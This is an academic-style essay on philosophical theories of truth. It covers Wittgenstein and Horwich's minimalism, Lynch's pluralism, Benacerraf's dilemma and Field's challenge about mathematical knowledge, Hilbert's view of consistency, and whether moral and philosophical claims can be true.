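Simon Blackburn argued in the journal *Mind* in 1998 that a single thin word "true" is compatible with deep differences between kinds of discourse. Wittgenstein's comparison of words with the handles in a locomotive cab (§12) helps to show how. The handles look alike because people have to grip them all, but one opens a valve by degrees, another is a switch with two positions, and another works a pump. "Is true" can likewise follow a report about the weather, a moral judgement or an equation. We can't infer from this shared, thin word that all three describe the world in the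 same way, or that there are no differences between them left to study.

Blackburn's position fits the texts well. He agrees with Horwich about the equation in §136, and his position explains why Wittgenstein wrote so much more about particular kinds of statement than about truth. It also allows for the features of statements that interested Putnam and Diamond, without making them part of the meaning of "true".

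### A theory made of truisms

Even if Wittgenstein agreed with Horwich about the word "true", he might have objected to minimalism as a theory. He wrote in §128 that if anyone tried to advance theses in philosophy, no one could debate them, because everyone would agree with them. If the equivalence schema records how we use "true", as "Only the king can be in check" records a rule of chess, then its instances are not discoveries about truth. Yet Horwich calls them the axioms of a theory and claims that they help to explain every fact about truth. This looks like the kind of explanation that Wittgenstein wanted philosophers to stop borrowing from science.

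Horwich's answer depends on what counts as a theory. He takes Wittgenstein to oppose theories that reduce a concept to something simpler or reveal a hidden nature behind it. Minimalism does neither, since it collects truisms that every competent speaker accepts and denies that anything deeper unifies them. Wittgenstein also saw no conflict between describing how words are used and saying true things about their use. In the interview with Berfrois, Horwich insists that Wittgenstein believed his own philosophical remarks were fundamentally true.

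This is a good defence of the instances of the schema, which are clearly not scientific hypotheses. It is less convincing for Horwich's claim that the concept of truth serves *merely* to help us generalise, because that claim is meant to explain why we have the concept, and evidence about how people use the word could count against it. A strict follower of Wittgenstein would treat generalising as one use of "true" among several. The blog post *Was Wittgenstein right?* calls it "deeply unWittgensteinian" to reduce Wittgenstein's philosophy to four claims. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wittgenstein's Metaphilosophy*, a review of Horwich's book of that name, praises his defence of Wittgenstein's opposition to theories, but describes his reconstruction, with its eight-stage programme for dealing with philosophical problems, as out of touch with what makes Wittgenstein important. If these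 critics are right, Horwich has misjudged how close he is to Wittgenstein, but his account of truth may still be correct.

### Lynch's reply

Michael Lynch, a pluralist about truth, replied to Horwich's essay in the same newspaper within days, in *Of Flies and Philosophers* (Lynch, 2013). He largely accepts Horwich's reading of Wittgenstein but thinks the position itself overgeneralises. Horwich assumes that truth has either one nature or none, and Lynch points out that it might have several. Perhaps statements about the physical world are true because they correspond to reality, while statements about mathematics or political rights are true because they fit into a theory that coheres with the rest of what we know. Correspondence and coherence theorists would then each be right about some truths but wrong to extend their theory to all of them.

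This exposes a gap in Horwich's argument, since the failure of every single definition does not show that truth has no nature. But it does not establish pluralism, because physics and mathematics might differ only in what their statements are about and how people support them, as Blackburn's position allows. Lynch would have to show that there are also different ways of being *true*.

Lynch also denies that philosophers should only describe. John Locke's claim that people have rights was meant to change how they lived, and Lynch thinks philosophers sometimes need to change ideas about truth too. His example is the idea that truth is authority, so that whatever God, the King or the Party commands or accepts is true. He says this idea still lurks in many people's worldviews and has been used for centuries to stifle dissent. He argues that philosophers have to risk new metaphysical theories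 to free people from it.

The equivalence schema alone is a stronger objection to this idea than Lynch allows. If truth were whatever the Party accepts, it would have rained yesterday if and only if the Party accepted that it rained. Anyone who knows that the Party can't change yesterday's weather can reject the definition without a rival theory of truth. But this argument works only if people already use "true" as the schema describes. If a society taught its children to call a statement "true" whenever the Party announced it, a description of their usage would just record this. A follower of Wittgenstein could say that their word did not mean what ours does, but that would not give the society a reason to adopt ours.

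## What mathematical truths could correspond to

Mathematics looks like a good case for Lynch's suggestion that some truths consist in coherence, because mathematicians support their claims with proofs rather than by observing numbers. But we talk about numbers in the same grammatical forms we use for physical objects such as cities, which makes it hard to believe that "true" works differently in the two cases.

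### Cities and perfect numbers

Paul Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, turned this conflict into a dilemma that still dominates the philosophy of mathematics. He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

"At least three large cities are older than New York" and "At least three perfect numbers are greater than 17" seem to have the same form: at least three things of a certain kind bear a certain relation to a named thing. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The next three are 28, 496 and 8,128, so the sentence about numbers is true. On Tarski's approach, the sentence about cities is true if and only if at least three large cities are older than whatever "New York" refers to. If we treat the sentence about numbers the same way, it is true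 if and only if at least three perfect numbers are greater than whatever "17" refers to. Since it is true, "17" must then refer to something, and perfect numbers must exist.

Benacerraf calls this the standard view. Its main advantage is that the same logic and the same account of names, predicates and words like "there are" apply to the whole language. We infer "There is a perfect number greater than 17" from "28 is a perfect number greater than 17" in the same way that we infer "There is a city older than New York" from "London is a city older than New York". If sentences about numbers worked differently, we would need a separate explanation of why the inference about 28 is valid. Many arguments also combine mathematical and non-mathematical claims. For example, if Ann's shelf holds seven books and seven is prime, then the number of books on Ann's shelf is prime.

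The standard view makes mathematical knowledge hard to understand. Benacerraf favoured a causal account of knowledge. On that account, if Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle must help to explain, in some suitable causal way, why she believes that it is one. Numbers, as people usually conceive of them, are outside space and time and have no effects, so the fact that 28 is a perfect number cannot help to cause anyone's belief that it is.

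If mathematical truth is just derivability from axioms, mathematical knowledge is easier to explain, because people can write proofs down and check them. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, the axioms neither prove nor disprove some sentence of arithmetic. If every sentence of arithmetic is true or false, then either that sentence or its negation is true but not derivable, so truth is not derivability from those axioms. We could revise the view to allow infinitely long derivations, in which we infer that every number has a property from separate premises about 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nobody could finish such a derivation, though, so the revised view loses the original's advantage in explaining knowledge.

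Benacerraf also objects that derivability may have nothing to do with truth. We could divide sentences into two groups by any rule, such as whether the logical symbol for "if" appears an even number of times, and call one group "true". Anyone who offers derivability as the condition for truth has to explain why meeting it makes a sentence true, and he thinks that explanation has to draw on what the words refer to. The resulting dilemma is that if we explain mathematical truth as we explain other truth, we can't see how people know any mathematics, but if we explain it in a way that makes mathematical knowledge easy to explain, we can't see why it is truth.

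### Why are mathematicians usually right?

Few philosophers now accept the causal theory of knowledge. In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (2016), Clarke-Doane points out that Alvin Goldman, who originated the theory, meant it to cover only empirical knowledge, and that it works badly even there, for instance with general truths. The theory's rejection might suggest that the dilemma has gone away.

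Hartry Field restated Benacerraf's problem in 1989 without assuming any theory of knowledge. He granted that there are mathematical objects, that the standard theories are true of them and that we have some reason to believe in them. Mathematicians' beliefs match the facts over an enormous range of cases. They believe, for example, that 28 is a perfect number and 27 is not, and they are right. Field asked what could explain this match. If an explanation seems impossible even in principle, he argued, this undermines our belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons we had for it. Proofs explain part of the match, since they lead from true axioms only to true theorems, but they don't explain why mathematicians chose true axioms.

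Field's challenge is narrower than general scepticism. We can explain why eyesight is mostly reliable by describing light, eyes and evolution. This explanation would not persuade someone who doubted everything we see, since scientists used their eyes to arrive at it, but it does show how our beliefs about trees come to match the trees. We seem to have no similar explanation for beliefs about objects that have no effects.

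Clarke-Doane argues that it is surprisingly hard to say what the missing explanation would be. Perhaps we have to show that our mathematical beliefs are *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been false. If the mathematical facts could not have been different, our beliefs are at risk only if we could easily have had different ones. But evolution may have made our simplest mathematical beliefs inevitable, and the rest of mathematics may be the best way to organise those. (Clarke-Doane admits that this evidence is speculative, and that evolution most clearly favoured beliefs about quantities of things around us, which are not yet beliefs about numbers.)

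Perhaps instead we have to show that our beliefs are *sensitive*, meaning that we would not have held them if they had been false. On the usual account of such conditionals, beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive, because there is no possible situation in which 28 is not a perfect number. Or perhaps the mathematical facts have to help explain why we believe in them, which is not obviously impossible either. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has suggested that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 = 5.

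Clarke-Doane proposes that new information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. If he is right, and mathematical beliefs are both, no challenge to them is left. The hardest case he raises for his proposal is a machine that labels sentences as logically valid or invalid. We rely on it for five sentences, which it labels "valid", and then learn that it was stuck on that label. We should surely stop trusting those results. Yet if the sentences are valid, they could not have been invalid, and the stuck machine could not easily have labelled them differently. Clarke-Doane answers that we could easily have given it other sentences, and would then have had false beliefs about validity.

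This answer works only if beliefs about those other sentences count as beliefs of the same kind, and Clarke-Doane concedes that the proposal may fail without a principled way of sorting beliefs into kinds. So Field's challenge survives, though it looks less decisive than it once did. It also seems to have more force against some mathematical beliefs than others. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane separates the question of what justifies our belief in the axioms from the question of why that belief is true by more than coincidence, and says the second question arises to the extent that we could easily have believed otherwise. It is hard to imagine people believing that 2 + 3 = 4, but easy to imagine mathematicians settling on different axioms about infinite sets.

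### The correspondence theorist's options

A correspondence theorist who accepts the standard view without amendment is a *platonist*. Platonists believe that numbers and sets exist outside space and time, and that mathematical truths correspond to facts about them. This is the simplest account of mathematical truth, but it makes mathematical knowledge the hardest to explain. Gödel thought we have something like a perception of sets, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true", and that we can also test axioms by their consequences, much as physicists test theories. Some axioms about very large infinities have consequences about whole numbers that we can check by calculation, case by case. Benacerraf replied that we know nothing about how intuition would give us knowledge of sets, whereas we know something about how sight gives us knowledge of trees. Checking the consequences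 doesn't solve this problem, because if calculations are also about abstract objects, we still need to know why we can trust them.

*Structuralists* think that platonists are wrong about what kind of thing a number is. In a 1965 paper, Benacerraf pointed out that mathematicians can identify the whole numbers with sets in several ways. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann both identify 0 with the empty set, ∅, and 1 with {∅}, the set whose only member is ∅. But Zermelo's 2 is {{∅}}, whose only member is 1, while von Neumann's is {∅, {∅}}, whose members are 0 and 1. Arithmetic works equally well on either version, so there seems to be no point in asking which is the real 2. Structuralists conclude that a number is only a position in a pattern, and that "Seven is prime" is true because of how the positions are related.

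But if the pattern exists independently of anything that fits it, it is just as remote from us as platonic numbers. If it doesn't, the structuralist has to read "Seven is prime" as a claim about every endless series of the right form. If the world contains no endless series, this claim is true only because there are no such series to make it false, and the claim that in every such series seven is *not* prime is true for the same reason. Structuralists can avoid this by talking about all *possible* series, but then they have to explain how we know what is possible.

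*Fictionalists* accept the standard view of what mathematical sentences mean but deny that there are any numbers. On their view, "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" and "Seven is prime" are false, although both are true in the story that mathematicians tell, just as "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories. We can know the story without any contact with numbers. The drawback is that almost everything in a mathematics textbook is untrue. Some sentences are still true, but for the wrong reason. "There is no largest prime number", for example, is true because there are no prime numbers.

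Fictionalists also have to explain why false sentences are so useful to engineers. Field, who has defended fictionalism since 1980, tried to show that scientists could in principle do without numbers, and that mathematics only shortens arguments they could have given without it. He worked this out for Newton's theory of gravitation. Clarke-Doane argues that mathematics is not dispensable in this way.

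### Correspondence in two steps

Gila Sher (2015), in *Truth as Composite Correspondence*, argues that a mathematical truth doesn't have to correspond to reality as directly as "London is older than New York" does. Suppose there are three books on a table. The feature of threeness belongs to the property of being a book on the table, not to any individual book, because exactly three things have that property. Sher calls such features *formal*. They stay the same if we replace each thing with a different one, so three apples have the same formal feature as three books. Nobody has to believe in a platonic realm to agree that the world contains such features, and she thinks mathematics studies the laws that govern them.

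On Sher's view, "1 + 2 = 3" corresponds to a law about properties: if exactly one thing is F, exactly two things are G, and nothing is both, then exactly three things are F or G. The numerals "1", "2" and "3", however, look like names of individuals. Sher suggests that people may find it easier to reason about individuals than about properties of properties, and so posit an individual, the number 3, to represent the property of having exactly three instances. The numeral "3" refers to this individual, and through it to the property. She calls this *composite correspondence*.

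Several old problems then look easier. It doesn't matter whether we use Zermelo's definition of 2 or von Neumann's, because we judge posits by how well they serve their purpose. We can apply arithmetic to books because arithmetic was always about features of things like books. And we don't need to explain how anyone perceives the number 3, only how we can see that there are three books on a table, which is much less mysterious.

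Sher's account gives up the parallel between Benacerraf's two sentences, because "New York" refers to a city, while "17" refers to something we have posited and only through it to a feature of the world. Sher accepts this because she thinks grammar is a poor guide to what exists. Infinity raises a further difficulty. We can learn what it is for a property to have three instances by looking at books on a table, but we could never inspect a collection with infinitely many members, and set theorists distinguish endlessly many sizes of infinite set. Sher replies that formal laws are necessary, so they have to hold for possible as well as actual cases, and that this is why mathematicians need so many posits. But then truths about large infinities correspond to laws about what is possible, and Field can ask again why mathematicians are right about those laws.

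In 2012 the essayist and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed instead that the truth of sentences depends partly on physical facts and partly on what axioms imply. If Ann's shelf holds seven books, "The number of books on Ann's shelf is prime" is true partly because of what is on the shelf and partly because the axioms of arithmetic imply that seven is prime. This is an appealing account of applied mathematics, since it explains why we have to count the books but don't need observation to establish that seven is prime.

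For pure mathematics, however, Yudkowsky's proposal is close to the view that truth is derivability, so Gödel's theorem is a problem for it. The proposal does better if the axioms are *second-order*, meaning that they generalise over all properties of numbers as well as numbers. Such axioms describe only one structure, and every sentence of arithmetic or its negation follows from them. But no system of rules that a computer could check lets us derive everything that follows, and logicians usually explain "follows" in terms of sets, so we would then need to explain how we know about sets.

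### Are consistent axioms true?

Someone who can find nothing for mathematical truths to correspond to may say instead that consistency is enough for truth. The most famous statement of this view is in David Hilbert's 1899 letter to Gottlob Frege. Frege had remarked that because axioms are true, they do not contradict one another. Hilbert answered that he had always said the opposite. In his view, if no contradiction follows from a set of axioms, however arbitrarily chosen, then "they are true, and the things defined by the axioms exist" (quoted in Doherty (2017), *Hilbert on Consistency as a Guide to Mathematical Reality*).

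Doherty argues that Hilbert was mainly making a point about the order of proof. Frege thought we establish that axioms are consistent by showing that they are true of something. Hilbert believed we could show directly that no contradiction follows from them, without first assuming that points or lines exist, and then conclude that they do. He also had an unusual idea of what axioms are about. In the same letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, he called a theory a "scaffolding or schema of concepts". If love, law and a chimney-sweep were related in the way his axioms require of points, Pythagoras' theorem would hold for them too.

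Whatever Hilbert meant, consistency can't be enough for truth as people ordinarily understand it. The best-known problem concerns the *continuum hypothesis*. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that we can't pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis states that no set of real numbers has a size in between. Gödel showed in 1938 that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when we add the hypothesis. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the same holds when we add its denial. So if every consistent set of axioms were true, the continuum hypothesis would be both true and false.

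Mathias (2000), in *simultaneous truth of consistent statements*, finds no sign in the letter that Hilbert foresaw such a choice between additions that are each consistent but conflict with each other. He reads Hilbert as imagining a single complete theory, which we reveal piece by piece as we learn which further axioms are consistent with the ones we have.

One could say that there is no fact about the continuum hypothesis, but it is harder to say this about a second example, from arithmetic. Gödel showed how to code proofs as whole numbers, so that some sentences of arithmetic are in effect about proofs. Let Con be the sentence that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the usual axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem we can't derive Con from them. We can then add the denial of Con to the axioms without producing a contradiction,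 because a contradiction would mean that the original axioms imply Con.

The enlarged theory is therefore consistent if arithmetic is. But it includes the claim that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof and so no such number, which means the enlarged theory is consistent but false of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

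Defenders of Hilbert's slogan can reply that the theory is right about something else. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent first-order theory, one that generalises over things but not over their properties, has a model, a structure that the theory describes correctly. (Doherty warns against reading this theorem back into Hilbert's letter, since in 1899 Hilbert had neither a formal system of deduction nor the modern notion of a model.) A structure that fits arithmetic plus the denial of Con contains the ordinary numbers and, after them all, further elements that we could never reach by counting. One of these fits the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction", though it doesn't code any proof that someone could write down.

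Mark Balaguer turned this reply into a version of platonism on which all the mathematical objects that could logically exist do exist, so every consistent theory is true of some of them. The continuum hypothesis, for example, would hold for some sets and fail for others, much as Euclid's parallel axiom holds on a flat surface and fails on some curved ones. Clarke-Doane reports that even Field thinks this view answers the challenge about reliability, since mathematicians would have been right about something whatever consistent theory they had come up with.

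Balaguer's view that every consistent theory describes some mathematical objects is reasonable for sets, but it is not a coherence theory. On his view, the objects make the theory true, and consistency only guarantees that there are some. The view is strange for arithmetic, because people who claim that seven is prime, or that a set of axioms is consistent, mean to talk about the ordinary numbers and about proofs that someone could in principle write down. If Con, the formal statement that arithmetic is consistent, and its denial are equally correct, there is no plain fact about whether arithmetic is consistent, and we can't use consistency to decide which theories describe something. Balaguer treats consistency as a basic notion instead of defining it through coded proofs, but he would still have to admit that either the theory with Con or the theory with its denial is right about whether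 arithmetic is consistent.

Coherence theorists don't have to accept every consistent mathematical theory, because they require truths to cohere with a specified set of propositions. If that set contains what mathematicians believe, it excludes the denial of Con, because mathematicians believe that arithmetic is consistent. The standard axioms leave the continuum hypothesis open, so on this version it may be neither true nor false. Clarke-Doane notes that realists typically refuse to take sides on it for a similar reason, namely that neither the hypothesis nor its denial belongs to the best systematic account of what we already believe. But a realist can still think there is an answer we haven't found.

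### Wittgenstein on Hardy's mountains

G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician of his time, wrote in a 1929 article that mathematical truth is in some sense "part of objective reality", and that theorems are true or false independently of our knowledge of them. He gave three examples: every number is the sum of four squares (true), every number is the sum of three squares (false, since 7 is not), and every even number is the sum of two primes (true or false, though nobody then knew which). He compared the mathematician to an observer who looks at a distant mountain range and notes down the peaks.

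Wittgenstein discussed Hardy's article in lectures at Cambridge in 1939, which survive in his students' notes. Bold (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Later Wittgenstein on ‘Truth’ and Realism in Mathematics*. Wittgenstein began with the claim that mathematical propositions can be true or false. He said it is clear only that we affirm some of them and deny others. We could replace "It is true that" with "A reality corresponds to", but we would still be stating a truism until we explained *how* the reality corresponds. Hardy plainly meant more than a truism. Wittgenstein thought Hardy was comparing mathematics with physics, and that the comparison was misleading.

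His explanation was that words spread from familiar uses to remote ones. "Picture" makes us think of a painting on a wall, but we can also call a map a picture of the globe, or a man's handwriting a picture of his character. This does no harm unless we expect the new use to share every feature of the old one. The familiar use of "reality" is for things we can point at and call "this". We can settle a doubt about whether there is a chair in the next room by going and pointing at it, but we settle a doubt about whether 496 is perfect by adding up its divisors.

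Wittgenstein also stressed that we often use mathematical propositions as rules for describing things. In Bold's example, one person counts four apples in one box, another counts three in a second box, and a third counts eight altogether. We would conclude that someone miscounted or added an apple, not that 4 + 3 = 8. We would give up "There are seven apples in the boxes" if we found eight, but we keep "4 + 3 = 7" and use it to judge the counts.

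Bold argues that the same criticism applies to the dilemma about cities and perfect numbers. Benacerraf first infers from the shared grammar of his two sentences that both describe objects, and only then notices that we have no contact with the objects one of them describes. Wittgenstein would have us start with how people settle each question. We study historical records to find out how old cities are, but we calculate to find out whether there are perfect numbers greater than 17. Once we see this difference, we have no reason to expect knowing about 28 to be like knowing about London, or to be puzzled when it isn't.

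This weakens the demand for contact with numbers, but Benacerraf's case for the standard view rests on logic as well as grammar. We reason about books and numbers together, as in the argument about Ann's shelf, and such arguments never seem to take us from truths to a falsehood. If "true" and "refers" work differently in the two subjects, we need to explain why these arguments succeed. A follower of Wittgenstein could say that they succeed because arithmetic gives us rules for describing shelves. That is plausible for "4 + 3 = 7", but it is less clear what the continuum hypothesis could be a rule for describing.

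Interpreters also disagree about whether Wittgenstein identified mathematical truth with provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Philosophy of Mathematics* holds that until at least 1944 he thought mathematical truth was purely a matter of syntax and involved no reference to anything. If so, he faces Benacerraf's objection that derivability may have nothing to do with truth. Bold denies that Wittgenstein held any such theory, and points out that in ordinary life people know that 2 + 2 = 4 without proving it.

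### What the equivalence schema leaves open

Deflationists can agree with Wittgenstein that "Mathematical propositions can be true" is close to a truism. Their account of the truth of "Seven is prime" is the same as their account of the truth of "Snow is white":

- "Seven is prime" is true if and only if seven is prime.

This T-sentence doesn't require a special kind of truth for mathematics. It also meets Benacerraf's demand for uniformity in one respect, since "true" works the same way in sentences about numbers and sentences about cities. But this would not satisfy him, because he thought a definition of truth could imply all the T-sentences and still be inadequate if it didn't explain truth through reference. A deflationist can give a similar account of reference, on which "seven" refers to seven if there is such a thing.

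The T-sentence doesn't settle whether there are numbers. A platonist can accept it by accepting both sides, and a fictionalist can accept it by rejecting both. Anyone who accepts that seven is prime will find it hard to avoid concluding that something is prime, and so that there is at least one number. But this follows from arithmetic and ordinary logic, without any use of the word "true". Deflationism therefore implies only that we can't argue for or against platonism from the nature of truth, which isn't enough to avoid platonism.

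The T-sentence also doesn't explain how we know that seven is prime. Field's challenge is to explain why mathematicians' beliefs are mostly true, and we can state it without the word "true". If mathematicians accept that seven is prime, then seven is prime, if they accept that 28 is perfect, then 28 is perfect, and the same holds for almost everything else they accept. Deflationists say that "true" just lets us sum up lists like this one, but the list would need explaining even if we had no such word.

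In ordinary logic, the continuum hypothesis either holds or doesn't, so a deflationist who accepts that logic must say, by the schema, that either the hypothesis or its denial is true. The schema leaves open whether anything about sets settles which one is true, and whether mathematicians could ever find out.

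## Truth in ethics and in philosophy itself

Moral truths, like truths about numbers, pose a problem for the correspondence theory. Many people are sure that cruelty is wrong but doubt that the world contains a fact of its wrongness in addition to the cruel acts and the pain. Critics conclude that correspondence suits truths about snow but not truths about right and wrong. Some philosophers have thought the same about logic. The logical positivists accepted logical truths without accepting logical facts, and David Hume had earlier defined truth as agreement with either the relations between ideas or matters of fact.

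The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four replies that a correspondence theorist can make about a sentence like "Cruelty is wrong":

- It is neither true nor false, because it only looks like a statement (noncognitivism).
- It is false, along with all other moral claims (error theory).
- It is true because of facts of a more familiar kind (reductionism).
- It is true because there are moral facts (standing firm).

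### The wrongness of cruelty

Noncognitivists take "Cruelty is wrong" to express disapproval, or to tell people not to be cruel. This explains why people who sincerely say it usually try not to be cruel. But in the 1960s Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words without disapproving of anything. Someone can say "If cruelty is wrong, then paying others to be cruel is wrong" without having decided whether cruelty is wrong. Together with "Cruelty is wrong", this implies that paying others to be cruel is wrong, so "wrong" must mean the same in both sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* adds that people wonder whether abortion is wrong, or decide that they were mistaken about eating meat. Some philosophers hold that any sentence we can use in these ways can be true. Others, such as Simon Blackburn, still explain moral sentences through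 attitudes but call them true in the deflationist's undemanding sense, which makes it harder to tell them apart from realists.

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in 1977 that moral claims attribute objective values to actions and that there are no such values. But it can't be quite right that all moral claims are false. If "Cruelty is wrong" is false, then "Cruelty is not wrong" is true, and that sounds like a moral claim too. Error theorists usually answer that "not wrong" doesn't mean "permissible". They understand "Cruelty is not wrong" in the same way as "Thunder is not angry", which denies that thunder is angry without implying that it is calm. This is consistent, but it commits them to saying that burning a cat alive is not wrong, and most people are surer that it is wrong than they are of any theory about what exists.

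Reductionists look for an ordinary fact that makes "Cruelty is wrong" true. If the sentence were true because our society condemns cruelty, nobody could correctly say that their own society approves of something wrong. A fact about suffering is more promising. G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind in 1903, arguing that we can know that an act causes suffering and still ask whether it is wrong. This doesn't show that wrongness is something else, since people could once know that a glass contained water and still ask whether it contained H₂O. But chemists could settle their question by experiment, and it is unclear what would show that wrongness consists in causing suffering rather than, say, in violating rights.

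Philosophers who believe in moral facts have to say what role those facts play. In 1977 Gilbert Harman imagined someone who turns a corner, sees some children setting fire to a cat, and judges at once that this is wrong. The fire and the onlooker's upbringing seem to explain the judgement completely. By contrast, when a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton has passed, the proton is part of the best explanation. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain things too. For example, the children may have lit the fire because they are cruel. Moral facts may exist even if they explain nothing, because the fact that seven is prime doesn't seem to cause anything either. But a realist who says this has to meet Field's challenge to explain why our beliefs match such facts, and people agree much less about ethics than about arithmetic.

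### Why philosophy is the harder case

Philosophers also make claims they take to be true, such as "Knowledge requires true belief". This means that someone knows it is raining only if it is raining and they believe that it is. Most philosophers accept this claim, but in 1966 Colin Radford described a man who has forgotten that he ever learned the dates of events in English history, and who gives the right dates while convinced that he is guessing. Radford thought the man knew the dates without believing his answers.

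Error theory and noncognitivism are much harder to defend for philosophy than for ethics. An error theorist about ethics doesn't make a moral claim by saying that moral claims are false. But "All philosophical claims are false" is a philosophical claim, so if it is true, it is false. "No philosophical claim is true or false" has a similar problem, because if it were true, it would not be true. Its defenders could make an exception for it, but then they would have to explain why other philosophical claims aren't exceptions too.

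In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein accepted a conclusion of this kind. He held that a sentence says something only if it pictures a situation that may or may not obtain. "Knowledge requires true belief" pictures nothing, because if it is right, it rules out no possible situation. Wittgenstein concluded that most philosophical sentences are nonsense, including his own, which the reader should use like a ladder and then throw away. He also denied that there are propositions of ethics. Ramsey answered that if philosophy is nonsense, we should take this seriously and not pretend, as Wittgenstein did, that it is important nonsense. Moreover, our only reason to accept Wittgenstein's conclusion is his theory of how sentences picture facts, and that theory is also nonsense if the conclusion is right.

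Rudolf Carnap gave a milder diagnosis in his 1950 essay "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology". He called a way of talking about some kind of thing, together with its rules, a *framework*. Inside the framework of arithmetic, we can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred and answer by calculating. "Are there numbers?" is trivial inside the framework, since five is a number. Philosophers who find that answer too easy are asking about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought the only sensible question at that level is whether to adopt the framework, a practical choice that depends on what is useful and has no true or false answer. On his approach, "Knowledge requires true belief" follows from our rules for "know", and the remaining question is whether a word with those rules is worth having. W. V. Quine objected that Carnap needed a sharp line between sentences that are true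 because of such rules and those that are true because of how the world is, and he doubted that anyone could draw it.

Amie Thomasson argues in *Norms and Necessity* (2020) that many metaphysical claims express rules for using words, although they look like descriptions. A chess teacher who says "The bishop stays on squares of one colour" seems to be describing a piece of wood but is conveying how to play. Similarly, "Knowledge requires true belief" conveys that we shouldn't say someone knows something unless we are prepared to say that it is true and that they believe it. The claim doesn't mention these rules, and it would still hold if English speakers had used the word "know" for guessing. Unlike Wittgenstein, Thomasson counts such claims as true, in the sense given by the equivalence schema.

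Timothy Williamson disagrees. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he asks whether Mars was always either dry or not dry. Planets dry out gradually and "dry" is a vague word, so we may have to study vagueness to answer. But the question is still about Mars, not about words, just as an astronomer who has to study how lenses distort light is still asking about stars. Williamson also denies that understanding a word requires accepting any particular sentence containing it. Someone with an odd theory of the word "every" may reject even "Every vixen is a vixen" and still be a competent speaker of English. Radford, a less exotic example, understood "know" as well as his critics did but denied that knowledge requires belief.

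Thomasson can reply that people often follow rules they can't state correctly, and that a theory may mislead them about their own practice. Her account is plausible for "Knowledge requires true belief", where philosophers mostly rely on what we would say about imagined cases. It is less plausible when our rules for using words leave a question open, as they seem to when philosophers ask whether consciousness is physical. If Williamson is right about such questions, a correspondence theorist has to apply the theory to philosophy too and accept very general facts, many of which could not have been otherwise.

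### Each theory applied to itself

A theory of truth is itself a philosophical claim, so it should be able to account for its own truth. If the correspondence theory is true, it corresponds to a fact, presumably the fact that truths are exactly the things that correspond to facts. Anyone who already accepts general facts, as Russell did, can accept this one. The theory faces a problem only when its defenders also hold a narrow view of what facts there are. Someone who thinks that all facts are physical, for instance, has to find a physical fact that makes the correspondence theory true. If there isn't one, they must give up one of the two views, but the argument doesn't show which.

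The coherence theory seems to have an easier test, because it need only cohere with the specified set. On Young's version, however, the set consists of things that people actually believe, and it may well support the claim that truth does not consist in coherence. We can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that truth consists in coherence with the specified set.
2. The claim that truth does not consist in coherence coheres with that set.
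3. So that claim is true, and truth does not consist in coherence.

The conclusion contradicts the supposition, so if line 2 is correct, the theory is false. Line 2 is a claim about people's beliefs, and it is quite likely correct, since most people think a claim's truth depends on how things are. Young could answer that this belief conflicts with others and so drops out of the largest consistent set, but then whether the theory is false depends on public opinion. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, just as a book is no more reliable for containing the sentence "Everything in this book is true".

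Deflationism can be applied to itself without difficulty. To say that deflationism is true is just to assert deflationism, and no further relation has to hold. But "The correspondence theory is true if and only if truth is correspondence with facts" is an equally good instance of the deflationist schema. Self-application therefore shows that deflationism is consistent with its own account of "true", but gives no reason to believe it. Of the three theories, only the coherence theory could refute itself, and only if its specified set contains beliefs that conflict with it.

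### Reflective equilibrium

A coherence theory of truth is more attractive when it is limited to ethics. In 1955 Nelson Goodman described a way of justifying rules of logic, and in 1971 John Rawls applied it to justice and called its result *reflective equilibrium*. We start with judgements we feel confident about, look for principles that explain them, and adjust one or the other when they conflict.

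Suppose Ann thinks that burning a cat is wrong and that bear-baiting is harmless fun. The principle that it is wrong to hurt animals for amusement explains her first judgement but conflicts with the second. She could limit the principle to pets, but she can't see why it should matter to a bear whether anyone owns it. So she gives up her approval of bear-baiting. She never compared a belief with a moral fact. Philosophers use much the same method when they test "Knowledge requires true belief" against Radford's example.

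If this is how we support moral claims, perhaps moral truth is just membership of a system in equilibrium. This view avoids some of the problems of a general coherence theory. It doesn't make the weather depend on what people believe, because Ann's beliefs about bears and pain can still be true by correspondence. And a moral system has to fit those beliefs, so it can't be invented as freely as a fairy tale.

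But equilibrium may give us justified moral beliefs without making them true. Bob might begin with different convictions and end with an equally coherent system in which animals don't matter. If coherence were enough for truth, "Bear-baiting is wrong" would be both true and false. We could say instead that it is true for Ann and false for Bob, but then they would no longer disagree. A coherence theorist might appeal to a system on which everyone would agree after enough reflection. But there may be no such system, and if there were, a moral realist would say that people had converged on it by discovering moral facts.

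Ann can also sensibly wonder whether her beliefs are mistaken even though they fit together perfectly. Her first judgements may all come from the same upbringing, in which case their agreement is weak evidence, like that of witnesses who merely repeat one another. Rawls recommended setting aside the question of moral truth while we compare moral theories, so realists can use his method as readily as coherence theorists can.

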